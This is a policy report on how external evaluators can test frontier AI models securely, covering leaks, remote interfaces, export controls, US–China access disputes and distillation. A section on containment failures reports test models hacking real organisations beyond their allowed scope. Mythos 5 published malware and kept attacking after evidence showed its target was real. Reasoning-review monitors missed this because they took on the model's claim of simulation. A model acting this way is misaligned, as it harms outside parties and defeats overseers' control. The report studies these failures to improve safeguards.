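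The reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview was easier to stop. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group used this person's access and guessed the model's location using information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. Members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

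Anthropic said that the report concerned the systems of one of its outside vendors. According to The Next Web, it had found no evidence that the access went any further. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, adds that Anthropic reported revoking the access. The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, never had its weights, so Anthropic could shut it out, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But the ability to revoke access does little good until the developer notices unauthorised use, and the group was still using Mythos Preview when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, about two weeks after the announcement.

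The contractor was not an evaluator, but the case is relevant to evaluation because every organisation with access adds people, accounts and computers that could fail. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across the 40 or so companies that Anthropic had approved. A team of five evaluators adds little to that number. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but that is a guess. The incident suggests that an outsider could reach the model with an insider's help. A state might well arrange such help, but the incident is not evidence that one did.

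### Failures to contain a model

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had reached people or computers outside the test, though no outsider had obtained a model. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents this search found, all involving test environments from the private evaluator Irregular.

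The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from fictional companies. Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, and then got further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

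Most of the public account of the misunderstanding comes from Anthropic. Irregular praised Anthropic's transparency and told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

Anthropic's view of the incidents also changed. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had restarted the models from points within the original runs with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were reckless about possible harm. In Anthropic's simulated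 version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI gave the models internet access on purpose, whereas the Irregular cases involved a mistake about the internet connection. AISI's staff wanted to measure what the models could do with the tools a human attacker would have, and they had switched off the developers' filters for the same reason.

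AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

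These figures are weak evidence of how often the models would act this way elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, thanks to alert members of the public. No agent broke out of its isolated environment, but none needed to, because each already had an open connection.

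The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They could have acted days earlier if a person or program had been monitoring the test as it ran.

Measures against leaks would not have prevented any of this. Anthropic reports that no model copied itself out in the Irregular incidents, and its weights could have been secure throughout. The depth of an evaluator's access does not predict this danger either. The agents needed only some tools, a network connection and a version of the model with its filters off, which even AL1, the shallowest of the three access levels, allows. An evaluator who studies the activations of a model without tools has deeper access but creates almost no risk of this kind. Hurel and colleagues, whose report came out before any of these incidents became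 public, recognised misbehaviour by the model as a separate source of risk. But they chose to concentrate on what people do, and their matrix has no column for model misbehaviour.

### Remote interfaces, site visits and sealed machines

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (GPAI means general-purpose AI), treat secure testing as a problem of information flow: the evaluator should receive the information the test requires, and nobody should receive anything else. They sort threats by how capable the attacker must be and how much the threat depends on intent. The threats range from an evaluator accidentally posting an access key online, which takes neither skill nor malice, to a state breaking into an evaluator's systems to steal a model. Keys that soon expire are a good defence against the accident, but few evaluators could hold off a state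 on their own, so what their systems contain matters a great deal.

Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, where the developer can keep the machines off the internet, supervise the work and check what visitors take away. They do not think this can be a general requirement yet, because governments may regard foreign inspectors as spies and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Voluntary visits are possible in the meantime. Visitors might still remember an important detail of the model's design after they leave. Working on site also makes evaluators less independent, since a developer who controls the room can influence what they see.

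With remote white-box access, the evaluator works through a gateway, which checks that each request is for a permitted operation, such as recording activations at a given layer. The job runs next to the weights in an environment with no other outside connection, and the gateway checks the result before releasing it. Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting each interface to the agreed test and also reviewing the pattern of requests, because a long series of harmless-looking requests could together yield something valuable.

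Some information gets out even if the gateway works perfectly. Hurel and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others, who extracted part of a commercial language model by querying it. Activations are more informative than ordinary output, so a remote interface that returns them probably reveals more per request. The evaluator also reveals information, because the developer's machines process every test prompt.

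An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. The developer could load the weights into it and the evaluator could load the tests, without either seeing what the other had supplied. Tlaie and Farrell consider enclaves the most promising way to protect sensitive inputs, though in 2025 they did not know whether one could handle a model with billions of parameters. A highly capable attacker may also be able to infer what happens inside an enclave from timing or power consumption. Homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on data without decrypting it, would in principle remove the need to trust the hardware, but it is far from ready for large language models.

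Other methods protect the results. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics to keep anyone from recovering the individual records behind them. This works well for an average over thousands of responses, but less well when the evaluator is looking for a single alarming response, which the noise may hide.

An evaluator who works remotely also needs some assurance about which model they are testing. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, can confirm that the developer did not swap the model during the tests. Somebody would also have to check the fingerprint of the released version to confirm that customers get the same model. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that a particular model passed a particular test without revealing the weights, but nobody knows whether they can work for the largest models.

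The size of the weights offers a cruder form of protection. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the test environment can send out at most one gigabyte a day, copying them would take 1,000 days, which gives the developer a good chance of noticing. Tlaie and Farrell recommend restricting bandwidth for this reason, along with isolating the network. But the restriction doesn't protect small secrets, such as a page of notes on how the company trained the model, which would pass through in a fraction of a second.

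Hurel and colleagues add standard precautions from computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their task requires. Logins require a second form of identification and expire automatically, and someone regularly checks for accounts that should no longer be in use. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for the technical measures, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for nearly all the procedures and contracts. These precautions are inexpensive, and most evaluators would have little reason to object. But least privilege makes it harder to follow up on unexpected findings, because an evaluator who finds something odd at one layer may have to apply for permission to look at the next. Time limits can also leave evaluators too little time to design a useful test. Expiry dates offer no protection before they arrive, and the group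 that used Mythos Preview gained access on the first day.

Containment requires separate measures that limit what the model can reach. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and revising the design of its tests. Isolation can fail, as OpenAI found in July, and a model on a sealed network cannot show what it would do with a real connection.

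Monitoring also has weaknesses. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the Irregular incidents, the live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A monitor that relies on the model's account of its situation can repeat the model's mistakes, so evaluators also need one that checks where the traffic is going.

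### The same test under three arrangements

For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a model's good results on a deception test depend on its recognising the test. She could write 1,000 prompts that resemble tests and 1,000 that resemble ordinary work, and record the model's activations at one layer after each. She would use these recordings to train a simple classifier to distinguish a suspected test from ordinary work, then apply it to 500 runs of the deception test and compare the runs with and without signs of suspicion. If each recording consists of 10,000 two-byte numbers, the 2,000 recordings take up 40 megabytes, which is 1/25,000 the size of a one-terabyte model.

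She sends the prompts through a remote interface and receives the recordings, along with those from the 500 runs. She can then train the classifier on her own computer and fully answer her question, provided the activations came from the model she asked about. The developer sees her prompts. A thief who broke into her computer would learn the width of one layer and something about how the model represents tests, but could not run the model.

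The developer could reduce even this exposure by training the classifier on its own machines and returning only 500 scores, but the evaluator would then find it harder to catch mistakes. For instance, if her test prompts were longer than the others, the classifier might have learned to detect length, and she could not tell this from the scores alone.

If the evaluator works on site, she gets the same answer and can pursue it further, for example by trying another layer the same afternoon or asking an engineer about a strange reading. The recordings can stay in the building. She leaves with her scores, her notes and her memory, and she may have learned more about the model's design than she could have through the interface. If she is a foreign national in the United States, what she learned could raise the question of a deemed export.

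If the evaluator has a copy of the weights, the classifier gives the same scores again, and she no longer has to trust the developer or its machines. But she has to provide the computers to run the model and guard the weights, because a thief could use them to run the model indefinitely without any restrictions.

For this question, giving the evaluator her own copy of the model adds a great deal of risk without improving the result. Access to raw activations through an interface seems the best compromise if the evaluator can verify the model's fingerprint. A site visit is better for exploratory work, where nobody can say in advance which measurements will matter. Containment is hardly a concern in the first part of the test, where the model only reads prompts. It would become one in the deception runs if the model had tools, and an evaluator with her own copy would have to contain it without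 the developer's monitors.

### Secrecy about findings

These arrangements govern what an evaluator can see and take away, but not what she can publish. A developer may want to limit publication to protect knowledge rather than the model. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It cautiously attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing this evidence could accelerate other developers.

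That reason is plausible. A rival who learns which methods make research faster can use them without access to Anthropic's weights, a danger the RUSI report calls capability reconstruction. If faster development is dangerous, publishing such methods could do harm. But Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to keep this material secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction each motive explains.

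METR could evidently criticise the company, since it also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers of METR's assessment still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A second evaluator or a government body could read the full version and report whether the evidence supports the estimate. This would share the secrets with a few more people without revealing them to Anthropic's rivals.

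*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides of a dispute at OpenAI over how staff should communicate with an evaluator. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

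The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

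Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee can break a rule about sensitive information while doing what they believe is their job, and a dismissal for a real breach can still make colleagues afraid to talk to evaluators. An outsider would need to see the policies and the messages to judge how serious any breach was.

Confidentiality rules can therefore weaken an evaluation even when the technical access is good. Tlaie and Farrell recommend non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties, but they warn that legal safeguards should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the Irregular incidents deals with part of the problem in advance. It gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees for an initial eight weeks. It also permits those employees to share confidential information, so they know they can talk to METR, at least about the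 subject the agreement covers.

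## Earlier controls on hacking tools and on model weights

METR and Anthropic could agree on what Anthropic's employees may share, but a contract is no defence if the law treats the sharing as an unlicensed export. Computer security researchers faced this problem a decade ago, when the rules governments drafted to restrict the sale of hacking tools also covered people who report software flaws.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

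The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty states, including the United States and most of Europe but not China, about which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Members agree on a common list, and each writes it into its own law. In December 2013 they added items connected with "intrusion software", which is software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections, and to take or change data or make the machine run someone else's instructions. Companies had been selling such software to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

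The list covered systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and technology for developing it. It did not cover the software itself, since that would have made anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop an exporter. The control on technology caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small program, called an exploit, to prove the flaw is real. An explanation of how the exploit gets past a computer's protections looks a lot like technology for developing intrusion software.

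BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. Researchers objected that they often report a flaw to an engineer in another country and may have only hours before attackers use it, whereas a licence takes weeks. Because of the deemed-export rule, a company might also have needed licences before its own foreign staff could discuss a flaw in the same office. Google expected to need thousands of licences. BIS dropped the draft, and in 2016 the US government asked the other Wassenaar members for changes.

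The members agreed on exemptions in December 2017, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that included them in October 2021. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which is mainly about chips and AI models, reprints the current wording, which says the controls on technology "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'". The regulations define vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", to fix it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the same kinds of people or organizations.

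The exemption therefore depends on who receives the information and why, regardless of the recipient's nationality. It covers an American who sends proof of a flaw to a programmer in Shanghai who maintains the software, but not one who sends the same proof to a friend in London who collects exploits.

Finished tools also fall outside it, because it covers only technology. For these tools, BIS created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows exports to most destinations without a licence application. The exception does not cover exports to the most heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea, or to most government users in China and Russia. It also does not apply when the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer without the owner's permission.

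An AI evaluator who finds a jailbreak and reports it to the developer is doing something close to vulnerability disclosure, but much of an evaluator's work is different. The Wassenaar exemption protects what a researcher passes on after finding a flaw. It does not help an evaluator get the access needed to measure whether a model can hack. It also does not clearly cover a warning to a government that a model is dangerous if that government has no part in fixing the model.

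Still, the episode shows that regulators can exempt safety work based on its purpose without abandoning the control, though they may be slow to do it. The exemptions took four years to negotiate and almost another four to reach American law, while Anthropic released several versions of Mythos in 2026 alone.

### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created the first US control specifically on model weights, under a new classification, 4E091. The control covered the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It defined "parameters" as any values learned during training.

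The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was mainly concerned that nobody could control a copy of the weights once it had leaked. It used the amount of computing as a stand-in for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

The rule included a worked example of how to count operations. For each item of training data, a simple model needs about two operations per parameter to process the item and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model with *N* parameters trained on *D* items therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. By this formula, a model with one trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion fragments of text. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished synthetic data from a single closed model, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model. This would have made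 it harder to stay under the threshold by distilling a larger model.

Published weights were exempt, in line with the general exclusion for published material. Closed models were also exempt if they had needed less computing than it would take to match the best published model, so the control would have covered fewer models as open models improved. Developers could rely on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) to work out whether their models qualified, so American government evaluators would have helped decide which models the control covered.

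### How the weights control treated evaluators

The rule made no allowance for safety testing. BIS's only licence exception for weights depended on where the recipient was based and how securely it stored them. Eighteen allies qualified, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The table shows how the rule would have applied to an evaluator who wanted a copy of a controlled model.

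| Evaluator | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| American organisation, with US citizens and permanent employees of any nationality | No licence |
| American organisation, with foreign nationals on short visits | Probably a licence for the visitors |
| Organisation based in Britain or another listed ally | No licence, if its storage met the security standard |
| Organisation based in Singapore, Poland, Switzerland or China | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |

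The deemed-export requirement did not apply to "permanent regular employees" of organisations headquartered in the United States or a listed ally, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). A Chinese researcher with a permanent job at METR could therefore have worked with the weights in California without a licence. The June 2026 order, by contrast, covered every foreign national.

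The security standard would have been a bigger obstacle for a British evaluator. It required dedicated storage devices, vetted staff, windowless server rooms, either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response, and the controls the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data. A government institute might have met it, but a small private evaluator almost certainly could not have.

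BIS cited work by small independent groups on "model safety and trustworthiness" as one reason not to control published weights, and added that wide availability lets governments and researchers assess the risks. It did not apply that reasoning to closed models, whose legitimate users it described as the developer and anyone who negotiated directly with the developer or a company deploying the model. The same document contained the exemption for vulnerability disclosure, so its drafters had an example of an exemption based on purpose.

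The omission had a limited effect, because the rule restricted little of the access that most evaluators need. It placed no new restrictions on API use, so black-box testing could continue anywhere. The weights control probably did not cover remote white-box access either, because activations and gradients are not values that a model has learned and so do not fit the definition of parameters.

The security standard for weights stored abroad included a test that remote interfaces could meet. Operators had to limit how fast each interface could send out information. If the limit would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow API, for example for ordinary use or fine-tuning. For a one-terabyte model, the six-month threshold is about 5.5 gigabytes a day. The evaluator in the earlier example, who needed 40 megabytes of activations for her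 deception test, would have used about ten minutes' worth of that allowance.

None of this took practical effect. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS said the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Seven Republican senators had warned that it would push other countries towards cheap Chinese products. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists objections to the rule about costs, growth and competition, but does not mention access for evaluators.

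BIS did not formally remove the classification for weights until November 2026, so the unenforced control was still in the regulations when the Commerce Department issued its June order. Since the removal, no published American rule has listed model weights as such. To find out whether a copy of a model's weights needs a licence, an evaluator or developer must now work from the general definition of technology or wait for a letter.

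### Remote use and rented computing power

The Diffusion Rule's hands-off treatment of APIs followed an older doctrine. Export controls apply to items, and BIS had repeatedly told companies that a computing service is not an item. In 2009 it advised that a company does not export anything merely by letting customers abroad run calculations on its machines. In a 2011 opinion it added that such a company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintained the machines holding customers' data. In 2014 it applied similar reasoning to software that customers use over a network without downloading it.

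These opinions gave anyone testing a model through an API a fairly weak guarantee. BIS wrote them to answer particular companies' questions, years before a general-purpose language model existed, and an agency can depart from its own interpretation, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

Until then, the argument over remote access had mostly concerned chips. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent time on them in another country. The Diffusion Rule tried to close part of this gap by warning cloud companies that helping such a customer train a very large model would probably lead to an unlicensed export of the weights. Dropping the rule seemed to reopen the gap, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

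Congress has considered a law to close the remote-access gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the bill had not become law by the time of the June order. Its supporters had rented chips in mind, but a general power over remote access to controlled items could also apply to models, if a model counts as such an item. Foreign evaluators would then need an exemption even for black-box tests.

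BIS acted on chips without waiting for the bill. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the chips are already abroad and their owner later starts serving such customers.

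"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. The main American threshold for an advanced chip is 4,800 units, so 2,500 chips at that level would reach the limit, as would far fewer of the most powerful chips. Data centres that share work over a network count together. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days to get a licence or may face restrictions on future exports.

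This rule regulates chip shipments according to what the chips' owner will do with them. It does not have to treat remote use as an export, so it can largely be compatible with the old opinions. However, Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also made contestable claims about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely.

Safety testing uses little computing power compared with training, so a Chinese evaluator would probably not reach the limit alone. But the limit applies to the data centre's combined service to all such companies, so an operator might find it simplest to turn away every Chinese customer, including a small company that only wants to run tests.

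### Whether a model's answers are exports

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that even if using a model is not an export of the model, the reply may be an export of whatever technical information it contains. American law defines controlled technology by what the information is for, and a missile drawing is equally useful whether an engineer or a model produced it. The article also considers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's separate and stricter rules for military technology.

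The Law Reform Institute tested the idea on models from four leading American developers. Working with a specialist in the arms regulations, its researchers asked plain questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The researchers kept the categories secret to avoid guiding others. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the tests show that models can produce material that looks controlled to an expert, but not that it would help to build a weapon.

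One reply is that models learn largely from public text, and published information is exempt. Just Security counters that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that a private answer to one user is not a publication. That seems right for a detailed new design but less so for a summary of a textbook, and an expert can need hours to tell which of the two an output is.

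On this view, the exporter is the company that runs the model. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so the company could be responsible even if the user tricked the model into answering. Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on the question when the article appeared. A strict reading would put almost every large AI company at risk whenever a foreign customer asks a technical question. The article recommends concentrating on the most dangerous subjects.

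The effects would be greater for evaluators than for most users, because evaluators deliberately ask for harmful technical detail, often from a version without refusal training. If a British official at AISI asked such a model how to guide a missile and got a good answer, the developer might have exported military technology to Britain without transferring the weights. A foreign member of an American team could cause the same problem while working in the United States. Developers worried about liability could withhold the version that evaluators most need.

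Just Security suggests that developers manage the risk among their own staff with technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. These involve logging what people ask the model, screening staff and restricting who can see the answers. Evaluators could adopt similar plans for their most sensitive tests. Logging would add little work, since evaluators already keep records, but a team with many nationalities might have to keep some members from seeing the results.

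## The Chinese request for Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026, within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed the company's staff for access to the model at a closed meeting in Singapore, and the staff refused. The news alarmed officials at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the US president. The New York Times reported the exchange in May, and Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* briefly summarises the Times report.

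The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted the meeting as a Track 2 dialogue, where experts unofficially discuss matters that their governments may later take up formally. Telecomlive's summary does not name the representative, the think tank or the American officials. The officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, but the summary contains no evidence beyond their word. It also does not specify what kind of access the representative wanted or why. No one has reported that the representative proposed a safety test.

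### How the two governments and the host could see it

The American suspicion is reasonable. Chinese think tanks often have close ties to the state, and a scholar from one would be taking a risk by raising a sensitive matter with an American company without permission. Governments also use unofficial meetings to try out requests that they can later disown. But Beijing's approval would not reveal the purpose of the request, since AISI is also part of a government and asks for access in order to test models. An open request also does not look much like espionage, although China lost nothing by asking and could still have tried to steal the model afterwards.

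The strongest argument for the Chinese request is defensive. Mythos Preview had found flaws in software used worldwide, many of them still unfixed, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in other unofficial US–China talks. Approved American companies could use the model to find holes in their own networks, while a Chinese bank running the same software could not. The National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying for the United States, was already using Mythos, according to two sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios could not establish what the agency used it for. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems, but a Chinese official would be unlikely to assume the same of the NSA.

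By August, officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China probably had a real defensive need, but a model that finds flaws in a Chinese power grid can also find them in an American one, and Anthropic would have had no reliable way to know whether a user meant to repair a grid or attack one.

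Some critics think Anthropic and Washington restrict Mythos too tightly. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the restrictions concentrate power in a few companies while governments neglect the work of making computer systems harder to attack. This is a good argument for spending more on that work, but a weaker one for giving Mythos to a rival state. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, went further in a personal blog post, partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026). Liu wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Better safety testing would not answer this objection, which is about who controls AI.

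Carnegie had its own reasons to bring the two sides together. In May, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, by Carnegie fellow Singer (2026), argued that both countries would soon have models capable of catastrophic harm and should discuss how to test them. Singer would limit what they discuss. For example, neither side should explain how it tries to get sensitive data out of models, or share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. Singer also wants the American government to consult AI companies, because they know the most about their own models. When experts discuss risks, some of them will occasionally ask for things they should not get. In Singapore, Anthropic's staff were able to refuse, and they handed nothing over.

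### Why access looked like acquisition

With most models, letting someone send prompts is much less risky than giving them the weights. That is less clearly true of Mythos Preview, because its danger lay in what a user could do with it. A Chinese team with an ordinary account could have started looking for flaws in American software the same day. Anthropic could have monitored the account and closed it, but the team would have kept any flaws it had already found.

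The team would also have gained an ability that no Chinese developer was thought to have. Geopolitechs reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put Chinese models six to twelve months behind Mythos, and that the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about seven months. Other measures showed a much smaller gap. On a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks between the two countries. Under the leaderboard's scoring system, that lead gives the American model about a 56% chance of winning a comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the best American and Chinese scores were 79.2% and 78.8%.

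These results are consistent with the estimates in months, because a model can be nearly as good at answering ordinary questions and still be well behind at difficult work such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw. Geopolitechs notes that the gap on the leaderboard was wider for expert-level tasks. Even a six-month lead can be worth guarding, because it gives the owners of vulnerable systems that long to repair them, which was one purpose of the limited release.

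Anthropic's existing policy also ruled out access. It does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries. It said that Chinese law can compel such organisations to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to build competing ones. The policy has no exception for safety researchers, so Anthropic's staff didn't need to decide what this representative intended, and their refusal isn't evidence that they thought the purpose was hostile.

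Suspicion of Chinese access continued after the refusal and was one motive for the export-control order in June, according to a Semafor report that O'Brien relayed in The Verge.

### The dispute over distillation

The fear that access would help China build its own models came from accusations that Chinese companies were already distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges.

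Tarun Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, estimated the effect of distillation in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast from the summer of 2026. Chhabra thought that American companies were six to nine months ahead of China and would be about 18 months ahead if nobody had distilled their models. By this estimate, distillation narrowed the gap by nine to twelve months. But Chhabra accepted that distillation cannot take a company to the frontier and that the company still needs a great deal of computing power.

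Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was more cautious on the same podcast. Baker put the lead at about six months and said that China's many talented researchers would have very capable models even without distillation. OpenAI distils its own models and lets customers do some distillation, so its complaint is about unauthorised copying by competitors. Baker was most concerned that the copies often have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

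Anthropic's logs are decent evidence that someone collected its models' answers on a huge scale, but weaker evidence of who benefited and by how much. To check Chhabra's estimate, a Chinese developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and publish the difference. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls on the chips they need, which gives it a reason to favour a high estimate. Baker adds that each American company sees only what happens on its own platform.

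The accusations became a dispute between governments. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, shortly after Moonshot released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response. According to The Business Times, Chinese officials were considering sanctions on American AI companies or adding them to a restricted list, but only if Washington acted first. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Huxiu reports that Beijing responded but did not withdraw from the planned AI talks.

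Evaluators can look suspicious because, like distillers, they send a model many questions and keep the answers, but they usually send far fewer. The tester in an earlier example needed about 3,000 attempts to catch a rare harmful answer, less than one five-thousandth of the traffic that Anthropic reported. A query limit would therefore obstruct distillers much more than evaluators. It would protect less well against someone who collected a few thousand long records of the model's raw reasoning, since a rival could learn more from each of these than from an ordinary answer.

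### What arms inspectors are allowed to see

Countries have faced a similar problem when letting foreign inspectors into factories that might make weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. Inspectors from an international organisation examine the site, rather than inspectors from the accusing country.

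The convention protects secrets through a procedure called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, so the inspectors do not learn what else the factory makes. It can also let them pick rooms at random instead of inspecting every room. But if the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden thing does not violate the convention. The US Senate agreed to ratification on the condition that no sample taken in the United States could go abroad for analysis.

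No member demanded one of these inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, so managed access has never been tested in the hardest case. But inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to declared sites under similar protections for confidential information.

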